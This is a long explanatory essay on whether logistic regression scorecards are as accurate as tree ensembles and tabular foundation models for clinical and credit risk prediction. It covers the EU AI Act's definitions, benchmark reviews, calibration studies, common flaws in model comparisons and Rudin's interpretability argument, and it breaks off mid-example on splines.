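The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except software for detecting fraud. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027. They apply only to an "AI system", which the Act defines partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions.

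Whether a logistic scorecard meets that definition could determine how much of the consumer lending market the high-risk rules cover. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission excluded from the definition systems used to speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". It acknowledged that such models can infer, but reasoned that they do not go beyond "basic data processing".

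Banks read this as an exemption for their ordinary scorecards. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, objects to the exclusion.

The sentence is hard to apply because logistic regression is a statistical model, not an optimization method. Software uses an optimization method to fit it. Read literally, the exclusion might cover only tools that make such fitting faster, and not a fitted score that a bank uses to refuse loans. However, the mention of models that can infer but do only basic processing supports the banks' reading.

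It is also hard to find a principle that separates logistic scores from ensembles. Software fits both to past cases, often by minimizing the same log loss, and once fitted, each always returns the same output for a given input. The difference is one of degree, and some models fall in between. Georgantas and Richiardi's boosted points come from the same family of methods as XGBoost, yet they fit in a printed table. Under the banks' reading, a logistic regression with thousands of overlapping terms would be exempt, even though nobody could audit it quickly.

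An exemption for logistic scores would spare small lenders paperwork for a method they have used for decades, and would encourage others to choose models that people can read. Rudin complained of the opposite incentive, in which secrecy rewards complexity. But the exemption would depend on the technique, not on whether the formula was published, short or accurate, so a logistic score as secret and inaccurate as the first Epic Sepsis Model would qualify. It would also overlook the harm to applicants, since being refused a mortgage hurts them just as much when the lender's model is simple.

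The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a bank that relies on them risks a judge reading the Act differently. It can limit the consequences by keeping the documentation and test results that the high-risk rules would require, which should not cost much for a short scorecard. Even if the courts agreed with the bank, it would still have to explain its automated decisions, because the GDPR's rules on them contain no exception for simple statistics.

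## How much more accurate are ensembles and newer models?

The best ensembles and the newest pretrained models usually rank people by risk better than logistic regression does. On four hospital datasets compared in 2026, a pretrained model's AUC was between 0 and 0.084 higher than logistic regression's. On general benchmarks, which cover many subjects besides medicine, linear models almost always do worse. The newest models' predicted risks are about as well calibrated as those of a good logistic regression, and clearly better mainly when data are scarce.

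### The 2019 review

For several years, the standard evidence that logistic regression was good enough came from one review, *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019). It found 71 medical studies published between January 2016 and August 2017 that had compared logistic regression with machine learning. The studies had a median of 1,250 patients and 19 candidate predictors, and 58 of them supplied AUCs for 282 comparisons.

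They checked each comparison for five problems. One was an unsound or unclear test of the models' performance. The other four were differences in how the two sides selected variables, handled continuous measurements, chose candidate predictors or corrected for rare outcomes. They rated a comparison as having a low risk of bias only if it was clearly free of all five.

Because an AUC can't exceed 1, they measured the differences on the logit scale, ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)). The last column of the table below converts the results back to the AUC scale, assuming the logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75.

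| Comparisons | Number | Machine learning's advantage in logit(AUC), with 95% interval | Equivalent AUC for machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.81) |
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |

Machine learning therefore had an advantage only in the weaker comparisons. But the review's title is stronger than its result, because even in the sound comparisons the interval includes an average AUC advantage of about 0.03 for either machine learning or logistic regression. The review also grouped a mixture of methods under "machine learning". The most common, the single classification tree, did worse than the others and lowered the average. The review does not cover tabular foundation models, which were not yet available.

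The findings on research practice have held up better. Christodoulou and colleagues found unclear or possibly biased testing in 48 of the 71 studies (68%), and 56 (79%) did not address calibration. The regressions were often crude, as only seven studies checked whether a predictor's effect was curved and 63 did not mention interactions. Some errors therefore favored machine learning by making its tests too easy, and others by comparing it with regressions that could have been stronger.

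### Later reviews

The 2025 meta-analysis *Comparison of machine learning models with conventional statistical methods* covers 59 studies of patients who had a blocked heart artery opened with a catheter. For each outcome, it takes the best machine-learning model and the best logistic regression or established risk score from each study that had both, and averages the AUCs of each group.

| Outcome | Machine learning | Regression or risk score | P-value | Studies at high risk of bias |
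|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, follow-up of a year or more | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.178 | 93% |
| Death, shorter follow-up | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.149 | 70% |
| Bleeding | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.261 | 89% |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.373 | 69% |
| Major cardiac events | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.406 | 86% |

The reviewers concluded that the two approaches were comparable because none of the differences was statistically significant. That is a poor reason, since all five differences favor machine learning, by 0.04 to 0.10. The test was also weak because it compared the two averages as if they came from unrelated patients. Each study had tried both models on the same people, which normally makes a difference much easier to detect.

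These gaps are probably overestimates. Using only the best of several machine-learning models from each study favors models that did well by chance. Some of the risk scores they were compared with had been developed years earlier on other patients, with fewer predictors. For long-term death, the gap was 0.03 when both models had similar predictors and 0.06 when they had different ones. But for short-term death, it was 0.06 with similar predictors and 0.05 with different ones, so differences in predictors can't fully explain the gaps.

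A newer model can fall behind an older score when both are tested on outside patients. The reviewers cite a validation study in which PRAISE, a machine-learning score for heart patients, had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.81 for the established GRACE 2.0 score. PRAISE also overestimated the risk of death within a year.

Averages across separate studies are even less informative. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed models that predict which stroke patients will remain disabled even after surgeons reopen the blocked artery. Four traditional models had a mean AUC of 0.83 and 18 machine-learning models had a mean of 0.81, but the models were mostly tested on different patients. Only two of them had any measure of calibration.

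In one small study from that review, with 115 patients, an ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of 0.56 on test data, a random forest had 0.87, and a penalized logistic regression had 0.90. Comparing only the first two models would have wrongly suggested that logistic regression could not match the random forest. The two regressions used partly different predictors, so the penalty may not explain all of the difference between them.

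### Models that arrive already trained

A tabular foundation model is neither a formula nor a set of trees fitted to the user's data. Its developers train a large neural network once, usually on artificial tables, and users then apply it to their own tables without refitting it. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, describe the training of a recent example, which runs roughly as follows:

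1. Choose at random how many rows and columns a table will have, and which columns will hold numbers or categories.
2. Draw a random network of causes and effects, give each link a random mathematical form, and generate data from it.
3. Reveal some of the variables as columns, keep others hidden, and make one the outcome. Discard the table if nothing in it predicts the outcome.
4. Give the neural network some of the rows with their outcomes, have it predict the outcomes of the rest, and adjust its internal weights to reduce the error.

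The first stage of this training takes 500,000 steps with 64 tables each, or 32 million tables in total. By the end, the network has learned a general procedure for making predictions from a table of examples.

To predict a readmission, a hospital would give the network the rows of its past patients, with their outcomes, and the new patient's row. The network models how the columns relate to one another and condenses each row into a list of numbers. It then compares the new patient's list with those of the past patients and returns a probability, without producing any coefficients or trees.

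The past patients' records, or numbers computed from them, are therefore part of the working model. To share the model, a hospital would have to share this data too, which raises privacy problems that sharing a table of five coefficients doesn't. Some of these networks can also run out of memory because they compare every row with every other.

TabPFN was the first widely used model of this kind. It is attractive for medicine because it needs no tuning and was designed for small samples, where boosted trees tend to overfit.

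### Eight datasets from one hospital

Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, compared ten methods on eight datasets from a Chinese hospital. They split each dataset into five parts, tested on each part in turn, and repeated this ten times with new splits. They tuned the logistic regression's penalty and the tree ensembles' settings within the training data, and used TabPFN as supplied. CatBoost, like XGBoost, is a program for boosted trees. The table gives AUCs for four of the datasets.

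| Prediction task | Patients | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke of unknown cause, from laboratory tests | 289 | 0.831 | 0.883 | 0.887 |
| Stroke of unknown cause, from heart ultrasound | 310 | 0.785 | 0.786 | 0.784 |
| Adenomyosis, a disease of the womb | 1,192 | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0.901 |
| Blood clot in a deep vein, in intensive care | 789 | 0.693 | 0.775 | 0.777 |

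TabPFN leads logistic regression by 0.038 on average, but the gap depends on the dataset. The three methods are practically equal in accuracy on the ultrasound data. On the blood clot data, logistic regression is far behind the other two, which suggests the data contain a pattern that a straight-line formula can't represent.

On the other four datasets, TabPFN had AUCs of 0.846 and 0.842 for repeat fractures, compared with 0.810 and 0.831 for CatBoost. TabPFN had 0.911 and CatBoost 0.918 for a fungal infection after influenza, and they had 0.871 and 0.869 for kidney injury. According to Wu and colleagues, TabPFN's difference from logistic regression was statistically significant on these four datasets and all the others except the ultrasound one.

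Those significance tests overstate the evidence because they treat 50 training and test runs as independent, when all 50 reuse the same few hundred patients. With enough repetitions, almost any difference would become "significant" for that sample, even if a new sample would reverse it. The gaps of 0.056 and 0.084 are still large enough to take seriously. CatBoost and TabPFN also work very differently, yet both show the same shortfalls in logistic regression.

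The results are similar on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better. Logistic regression and TabPFN tied at 0.192 on the ultrasound data, while on adenomyosis TabPFN scored 0.124 and logistic regression 0.134. The Brier score depends on both ranking and calibration, so a model with a lower score isn't necessarily better calibrated.

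A newer method can also be much worse. TabNet, a neural network for tabular data that is trained only on the user's data, had an AUC of 0.350 on the first stroke dataset, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Wu and colleagues ran the neural networks with default settings, but tuning them on two of the datasets did not change the overall ranking.

### Larger hospital databases

The advantage of foundation models seems to shrink as datasets grow. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) compares many methods on 12 small and medium-sized medical datasets and two large American intensive care databases. Foundation models did best with about 1,000 patients for training. With more than about 10,000, neural networks trained on the hospital data matched or overtook several of them. Boosted trees ranked higher on the large databases than on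 the smaller datasets.

Logistic regression placed above several neural networks designed for tables, including TabNet, in those rankings. The researchers' own addition to a foundation model ranked first, so an independent test of that result would be useful. They measured only how well the models ranked cases, and they recommend that future studies check calibration.

Whether tree ensembles or foundation models perform better can depend on the database. *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (Brima and Atemkeng, 2025) found that foundation models had the best average rank on emergency department records from Boston, while XGBoost led on intensive care records from many hospitals. The study did not include logistic regression, so its results don't show whether either is more accurate than logistic regression.

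### General benchmarks

TabArena is a public benchmark with 51 datasets, 38 for predicting categories and 13 for predicting quantities. It ranks methods by Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess, and fixes an untuned random forest at 1,000. The gap between two ratings gives the chance that the higher-rated method will do better on a given dataset:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

In *TabArena* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, a linear model had a rating of 856 with default settings, 882 after tuning, and 919 for a combination of several tuned versions. The boosted-tree program LightGBM had a rating of 1,532 with the same tuning and combining. The 613-point gap means LightGBM would be expected to beat the linear model on 97% of datasets, and the linear model did not come first on any dataset in the benchmark.

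Elo ratings exaggerate the practical difference because they count wins and ignore margins. A method that led by 0.001 on every dataset would get the same rating as one that led by 0.1. The benchmark's improvability measure is better for this purpose. It is the percentage by which the best method on each dataset reduces a given method's error. It averaged 30.6% for the combined linear model and 8.3% for LightGBM. If the error is 1 − AUC, a 30.6% reduction would raise an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86. The averages include the 13 datasets where the task is to predict a quantity, so they are only a rough guide to risk scores.

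The top models have since improved. *Seldon TFM family* (November 2026), a report by the model's developer, lists ratings of 1,904 for Seldon and 1,998 for the leading model, LimiX-2-1016, on TabArena's official leaderboard. Ratings shift as new models join, but a linear model rated near 900 would now be expected to beat the leader on about one dataset in 500.

BeyondArena, a newer benchmark, has 142 datasets, and some of its tests use data from later periods or new groups of people, as in real use. On its classification datasets, Cheng and colleagues rate linear models at 853 to 949 and their own foundation model, which ranks 11th of 41 methods, at 1,219. The highest-rated linear model is 270 points behind the foundation model and would still beat it on about one dataset in six.

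### Credit scoring

Evidence that other methods predict better than logistic regression is older in lending than in medicine. *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring*, published in 2015 by Stefan Lessmann and colleagues, compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets. Several ensembles predicted default better than logistic regression. Lessmann and colleagues argued that beating logistic regression was no longer much of an achievement, and they recommended comparing any new method with a random forest.

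Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), including Lessmann, followed up that study in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*. They tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The foundation models TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 had the best average results, without any tuning. TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than logistic regression on every dataset. Foundation models gained most when the sample was small or defaults were rare, which is the situation a bank faces with a new loan product.

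Winning 14 times out of 14 is strong evidence that the advantage is real, but it doesn't show how large the advantage is. The results also cover only applicants whom a lender had accepted, because nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A model that ranks past borrowers better may have a smaller lead among all applicants.

### Are the predicted risks right?

A patient either returns to hospital or doesn't, so real data can't show whether a patient with a predicted risk of 13% truly had that risk. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, therefore simulated patients whose true risks were known. Ebrahim registered the analysis plan on October 8, 2026, before starting the main simulation, so the results could not influence the rules for deciding which model performed best.

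The study compared three foundation models, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with a penalized logistic regression called FLIC. The penalty keeps the coefficients stable when there are few events, and a correction to the intercept makes the average predicted risk equal the observed rate.

The 48 core scenarios combined three things:

- **Four patterns of risk.** Risk followed a straight line in log-odds, a curve, or a formula with interactions, or it followed a straight line but with a different conversion to probability.
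- **Three event rates,** 3%, 10% and 30%.
- **Four sample sizes,** 200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients.

FLIC had no curves or interactions, so its form was correct only for the first pattern.

The main measure was the average gap between each predicted risk and the true risk among patients given that prediction. Ebrahim called two models equivalent if the 95% interval for the difference between their average gaps stayed within one percentage point, or 0.3 points when the event rate was 3%.

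| Compared with FLIC, in 48 scenarios | Equivalent | Better | Worse | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 44 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mitra-v2 | 44 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| TabICLv2 | 40 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

All the wins came with 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, or about six events. Few statisticians would build any model on so few events. TabICLv2's four losses came at the same event rate with 3,000 patients.

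"Equivalent" is a loose standard here, as Ebrahim acknowledges. In 12 of the 48 scenarios, even the true risks counted only as equivalent to FLIC's predictions. With 3,000 patients and an event rate of 10%, FLIC's average gap from the true risks was 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, so no rival could have beaten it by a full point. The table is good evidence that foundation models rarely do much better or worse, but only weak evidence that they do equally well.

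A calibration slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With 200 patients and an event rate of 10%, FLIC's typical slope was between 0.72 and 0.75, despite its penalty. TabPFN-3.5's predictions were slightly too moderate, with typical slopes between 1.02 and 1.19 for samples of 200 or 500.

TabICLv2's problem came largely from one setting, which most users would never know existed. Its developers have it divide the log-odds by 0.9 before converting them to a probability, which makes every prediction more extreme. For the 70-year-old in the readmission model, this would change the log-odds from −1.9 to −2.11 and the risk from 13.0% to 10.8%. When events are rare, it lowers nearly all predictions. At an event rate of 3% and with 3,000 patients, TabICLv2's average prediction was more than 0.6 percentage points below the true 3%.

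Even a hospital that develops its model on 3,000 patients runs a real risk of poor calibration, whichever method it chooses. Ebrahim counted a model as calibrated, in a basic sense, if its average risk, calibration intercept and slope were all close to their ideal values. At event rates of 10% and 30%, FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 met this standard in 63% to 83% of samples of 3,000 patients. At an event rate of 3%, they met it in 35% to 50%.

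### Random designs and real patients

A fixed set of scenarios may happen to suit one method, so Ebrahim also drew 1,000 designs at random, with 4 to 30 predictors, 150 to 4,000 patients and event rates from 2% to 40%. The foundation models did better on these designs, beating FLIC by more than one percentage point in 25% to 38% of them, depending on the model, and never losing by that much. Their wins came mostly in small samples with many predictors.

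The core scenarios had only eight predictors, which probably explains part of the difference. A regression with 30 coefficients and 200 patients overfits much more easily. But a statistical summary of the random designs also predicted small losses for foundation models with 3,000 patients, which the core scenarios had not shown. In both parts of the study, foundation models helped most when there were few patients, but the size of the benefit differed.

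Calibration can also fail because the patients change. In real data from a large stroke trial, 80% of patients in the development population died or became dependent, compared with 55% in the test population. Every model's predictions were off by about 20 percentage points on average. When an analyst corrected the log-odds using two numbers fitted to 500 local patients, the error fell to between 1.4 and 2.3 points. In the simulations, the same correction made every foundation model equivalent to FLIC wherever it was tried.

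The correction can increase the error when it isn't needed. With 3,000 patients from the right population, correcting FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 or Mitra-v2 on 500 more raised the error by 0.4 to 1.1 points, because the smaller sample added noise. With only 100 local patients, the correction usually raised the error. In one scenario, TabPFN-3.5's error rose from 1.5 to 3.5 points.

### How comparisons go wrong

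Many published comparisons of logistic regression with machine learning have at least one of the following faults, most of which favor the more flexible model.

Part of an ensemble's advantage can come from how the logistic regression was set up. Suppose that a third of patients have low sodium, a third normal and a third high, and that their risks of death are 30%, 10% and 30%. A logistic regression with one coefficient for sodium gives everyone the same risk, because there is no overall upward or downward trend, and its AUC is 0.5. A tree separates the normal group from the other two and reaches 0.62. Adding one yes-or-no column for "abnormal sodium" would give the regression the same 0.62. Wu and colleagues tuned their logistic regression's penalty but included no curves or interactions, so better preparation might remove some of its 0.084 deficit on blood clots.

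An ensemble can look more accurate than logistic regression because researchers tried more versions of it. Suppose a researcher tests 20 equally good settings of a boosted ensemble on one test set and reports the best result. If chance typically moves an AUC by 0.03 in a test set of that size, the best of 20 independent results would be about 0.056 too high. Settings of the same model make similar mistakes, so their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the best result would be about 0.018 too high, which is still more than TabPFN's lead over logistic regression on adenomyosis. The usual remedy is nested cross-validation, in which the researcher chooses the settings in an inner set of splits and measures accuracy only on patients whose data weren't used to choose them. The reviewers of the coronary studies say that researchers routinely didn't do this.

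**Other leaks from the test data.** A researcher who selects predictors, fills in missing values or rescales measurements before splitting the data lets information from the test patients into the model. A foundation model can add a new kind of leak if its developers trained it on real public tables, because those tables may include the dataset that a researcher later uses to test it. Baesens and colleagues checked their datasets for such overlap, and Ebrahim excluded one model because of this risk.

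Test sets are often too small to compare models reliably. The median study in the 2019 review had 1,250 patients, and the median event rate was 18%. If such a study held back a fifth of its patients for testing, its test set would contain 45 people with the event and 205 without. By a standard formula, an AUC of 0.80 would then have a margin of error of about ±0.08. The difference in AUC between two models tested on the same patients can be estimated more precisely, but with a correlation of 0.9 between the two AUC estimates, its margin would still be about ±0.036, which is larger than many of the gaps researchers argue over.

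When an outcome is rare, some researchers duplicate cases or generate synthetic ones until half of the training patients have it. This makes little difference to the AUC but inflates the predicted risks. If 18% of the original patients had the event, balancing them would add about 1.5 to everyone's log-odds, and the 70-year-old's predicted risk would rise from 13.0% to 40.5%. Christodoulou and colleagues found that 21 of the 71 studies had used some method for unbalanced outcomes. Since most of the 71 never checked calibration, this inflation could easily have gone unnoticed.

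### "No significant difference" with 78 patients

Small studies can also mislead in favor of logistic regression. In *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery*, Juković, Stošić and colleagues (2026) followed 78 Serbian patients after surgery for a slow bleed between the brain and the skull. Six months later, 50 had a good outcome and 28 a poor one. With five predictors, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.885, logistic regression 0.881 and a random forest 0.870. None of the pairwise differences among the six methods they tried was statistically significant, and they concluded in the abstract that no machine-learning method outperformed logistic regression.

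That sentence is true of this sample, but it doesn't follow that the methods are equally good. Juković and colleagues acknowledge this. They calculate that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.031 between the best and worst methods, whereas the observed range was 0.015. Yet in the same paragraph they write that logistic regression "matched" the more complex algorithms, and give this as a reason to prefer logistic regression.

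The reported figures imply that the comparison between logistic regression and XGBoost was even weaker. The difference was 0.004 with a p-value of 0.901, which implies a standard error of about 0.03 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.06 in favor of logistic regression to 0.07 in favor of XGBoost. Almost every gap reported in the larger studies would fit inside that interval.

Other results from the same patients favor either method, depending on the measure and the predictors used. Without the most informative predictor, a rating of how well patients could look after themselves before surgery, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.779 and XGBoost 0.726. XGBoost had the better calibration slope, at 0.94 compared with 0.69 for the five-predictor regression. But a logistic regression with only three predictors had a slope of 0.83 and an AUC of 0.903, which was higher than the AUC of any of the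 six larger models.

The study was otherwise fairly careful. The researchers fixed nearly all the settings in advance, which kept them from choosing settings that scored well by chance, but XGBoost might have done better with tuning. They filled in missing values before splitting the data, using the outcomes of all 78 patients, but at most 2.6% of any predictor was missing, so probably little information leaked across the split.

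To demonstrate equivalence, researchers must decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit, as Ebrahim did for calibration. With a limit of 0.02 in AUC, a study like this one would need about ten times as many patients, even if it found no difference between the two models.

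## Why does the accuracy gap vary, and can a transparent model close it?

A plain logistic regression loses accuracy when risk follows a curve or one predictor's effect depends on another, and the formula has no term for that pattern. Ensembles can learn such patterns without an analyst specifying them, so they gain most where the patterns are strong and the data plentiful. Additive models, which fit a curve instead of a straight line for each predictor, are still readable and recover much of the lost accuracy on some datasets.

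### What a straight line misses

In the readmission model, each decade of age adds 0.30 to the log-odds, whether the patient goes from 50 to 60 or from 80 to 90. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) knows of no medical or criminal justice model for which a linear effect of age is appropriate. The risk of rearrest, for example, falls with age and then levels off. A straight line fitted to that pattern falls too slowly at younger ages and too fast at older ones.

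Interactions between variables can reduce a logistic regression's accuracy more. In an invented example, a hospital follows 400 patients, of whom half have a mechanical heart valve and half take a blood thinner. Patients with the valve need the drug to prevent clots, while patients without the valve gain little from the drug and may bleed.

| | Patients | Emergencies | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve and blood thinner | 100 | 10 | 10% |
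| Valve only | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Blood thinner only | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Neither | 100 | 10 | 10% |

Neither fact is any use alone. Of the 200 patients with a valve, 40 have an emergency, and so do 40 of the 200 without one. The same holds for the drug. A logistic regression with these two predictors gives both a coefficient of zero and everyone a risk of 20%, so its AUC is 0.5. The repair is a third column, the product of the other two, which equals 1 only for patients with both:

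L = −2.20 + 1.35 × valve + 1.35 × thinner − 2.70 × (valve × thinner)

This formula gives the correct risks of 10% and 30%, and its AUC is 0.66. No model could rank these patients better using the same two facts. The correction adds one row to a spreadsheet.

A tree with two levels of tests can also represent the pattern, but boosting may have trouble finding it. The algorithm chooses one split at a time, and a first split on either fact does not improve the fit, because the risk is still 20% on both sides. In real data, small chance imbalances are usually enough for it to make that first split. Patterns this pure are also rare, since most predictors have some effect of their own. A formula without the product still captures those effects, which helps explain why the gaps in published comparisons are usually a few hundredths of AUC.

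### When flexibility pays

A flexible model has to estimate more quantities from the same patients. Suppose the same four groups had risks of 18% and 22% instead of 10% and 30%. An analyst could give everyone the overall average, which is off by two percentage points for every group, or estimate each group's risk from that group alone, which is right on average but less precise.

| Patients in all | Typical error, one average for everyone | Typical error, one estimate per group |
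|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 points | 8.0 points |
| 1,200 | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 10,000 | 2.0 points | 0.8 points |

With 100 patients, looking for the pattern nearly doubles the error. It starts to reduce the error at about 1,200 patients. For the stronger pattern, with risks of 10% and 30%, about 45 patients would be enough.

People with identical records can have different outcomes, and this noise raises the number of patients needed to estimate a group's risk precisely. With 25 patients, the estimate has a standard error of 8 percentage points if the group's risk is 20%, but only 2 points if the recorded facts almost determined the outcome, so that the risk was 1% or 99%.

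Hu and colleagues argue that the typical medical dataset favors logistic regression on all these counts, because it has a small or moderate number of patients, a lot of noise, and a few well-chosen predictors whose effects are close to linear. They cite a study in which random forests could need more than 20 times as many events per candidate predictor as logistic regression. But logistic regression is often short of data too. In a 2023 review they cite, 73% of logistic regression models had fewer patients than the recommended minimum.

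"Flexible models need more data" is still a good rule of thumb for forests and boosted ensembles trained from scratch. Pretrained tabular foundation models are an exception, since they gained most on small samples.

Better predictors can also matter more than a better algorithm. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City, using trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records dating back to the 1880s. Boosting did no better than logistic regression. But power engineers could read the regression, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data and rebuild the predictors. Rudin reports that the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, whereas reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. This was one project with unusually messy data, and engineers could also have commented on plots of an ensemble. Still,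 benchmarks that use fixed datasets leave out the gains from rebuilding predictors.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Breiman wrote in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for accuracy. Rudin replies that Breiman compared black boxes only with models that were too simple or badly optimized. Breiman's own tree program, CART, dates from 1984 and chooses splits by rules of thumb, without checking whether a different tree of the same size would predict better. Newer software can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes.

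Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, but limits this claim to tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. One piece of evidence is a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model that people could read directly, and won a prize. According to Rudin, the black boxes predicted no better.

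Rudin now describes linear models as too simple for many problems, so the argument does not support the plain logistic score. Rudin says that additive models and small optimized trees suffice for most noisy problems. The relevant comparison is therefore between an ensemble and a good additive model, and an ensemble's lead over a linear model is not evidence against Rudin.

However, Rudin goes too far in claiming in 2025 that complex neural networks have made no progress on many noisy problems because they can't. Loan default is a noisy outcome, yet TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on every dataset that Baesens and colleagues tested. Those tests don't show how far it would outperform a carefully built additive model.

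### Rashomon sets

Behind the claim is a theory about how many good models a dataset allows. Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. For a given dataset and class of models, the Rashomon set contains every model f for which

loss(f) ≤ loss(best model) + θ

where θ is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. If the loss is the error rate and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to the set.

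Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, explain why a large set of good models probably contains a simple one. They assume that every complicated model has a simple one close to it, just as a staircase with enough steps can follow any smooth curve, and that models close to each other have similar losses. Under these assumptions, any wide enough region of good models must include a simple one.

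They give a stylized example in which the complicated class has 100,000 models and the simple class is a random sample from it. If 5% of the complicated models are good, a simple class of 104 models is enough for their guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, the simple class needs 5,156 models. They acknowledge that real simple models aren't a random sample of complicated ones, so these figures only illustrate the logic.

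Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, attribute the large size of the set of good models to noise. When outcomes are partly random, a model's measured error varies more from sample to sample. In a test on 500 people, the standard error is 1 percentage point if the true error rate is 5%, and 2 points if it is 30%. Complicated models then fit chance patterns and do worse on new cases. The analyst sees this in cross-validation and switches to a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models are good. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that this applies even if a complex process generated the data, because the analyst must still simplify to avoid fitting the noise.

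The links in this chain have different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Noise in the outcomes makes the loss more variable | Proof, for several kinds of noise |
| A more variable loss widens the gap between old and new data | Proof of an upper limit on the gap, which nobody can calculate in practice |
| Analysts respond by choosing simpler models | Simulation on four datasets, in which cross-validation chose shallower trees as noise increased |
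| A simpler class has a larger share of good models | Proof for full decision trees under stated assumptions, and observation on 19 datasets |
| More noise means more good models in a fixed class | Mostly observation, on 12 datasets with randomly flipped outcomes |
| A large set contains a simple, accurate model | Proof, if simple models approximate complicated ones closely and the loss is smooth |

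None of this proves that a simple model can match the best ensemble's accuracy on a particular hospital's data. The version of the theory that covers new patients depends on the models' true error rates for those patients, so an analyst can't check its main assumption.

Most of the results on noise also depend on scoring each prediction as right or wrong, which suits risk scores badly. In the heart valve example, the plain formula gives everyone a 20% risk and the repaired one gives 10% or 30%. With a cut-off of 50%, both predict that nobody will have an emergency, and both are right for 80% of patients. This equal accuracy puts them in the same Rashomon set, although the plain formula ranks patients no better than chance. Log loss does distinguish them, at 0.500 for the plain formula and 0.468 for the repaired one. Knowing that a simple model is in the set is therefore reassuring only if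 the loss measures what the model's users need.

The theory suggests an easy test. In 2019, Semenova and colleagues advised running several standard algorithms before searching for a readable model. If the algorithms perform alike on new cases, the Rashomon set is probably large, and the harder search is worth the effort. The algorithms did perform alike on the Chinese hospital's heart ultrasound data, for instance. Logistic regression trailed on the hospital's blood clot data, so an analyst would have to look beyond linear models.

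### Images, long records and labor

Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate in images and language, and attributes this to the lack of noise in the data. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so each example is highly informative and complicated patterns are worth learning. A single pixel also has no meaning that a coefficient could express. Rudin describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples, such as a typical sparrow's head. This network was about as accurate as the black boxes it was built from, though harder to train. Hu and colleagues also think machine learning has its clearest advantage in images, text and signals.

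Records with many predictors are a harder case for Rudin's argument, because they are still tabular data. A record with 1,000 predictors has 499,500 possible pairs, too many for anyone to consider individually as product terms. An additive model can handle thousands of predictors, as the 4,400-term readmission model did, but the reader then has thousands of curves to inspect.

Short lists of rules predict well only if someone has already prepared expressive predictors. Otherwise, the rules multiply until the list is hard to read. *Interpretable Representation Learning for Additive Rule Ensembles* (2025), by Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues, addresses this problem by allowing a rule to test a weighted sum of measurements. On ten datasets, the method matched the error of other rule methods with less complexity, and on seven it cut complexity by more than half. One of its rules for detecting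 forged banknotes tests whether 2.81 × variance + 1.5 × skewness is at least −0.28. That rule is short, but a bank clerk might prefer a longer list of three rules that each test one measurement.

Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take considerable computation and expertise to build, and that many organizations have no one trained to do it. She argues that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. This argument is persuasive for a national sentencing tool but much less so for a small clinic. There may also be a simple, accurate model that no one can find.

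### Splines and additive models

The smallest step beyond a straight line is a spline. In the readmission model, suppose that risk rises slowly until 70 and faster afterwards. An analyst can replace the single age term with two:

0.10 × (age − 50)/10 + 0.50 × max(0, age − 70)/10

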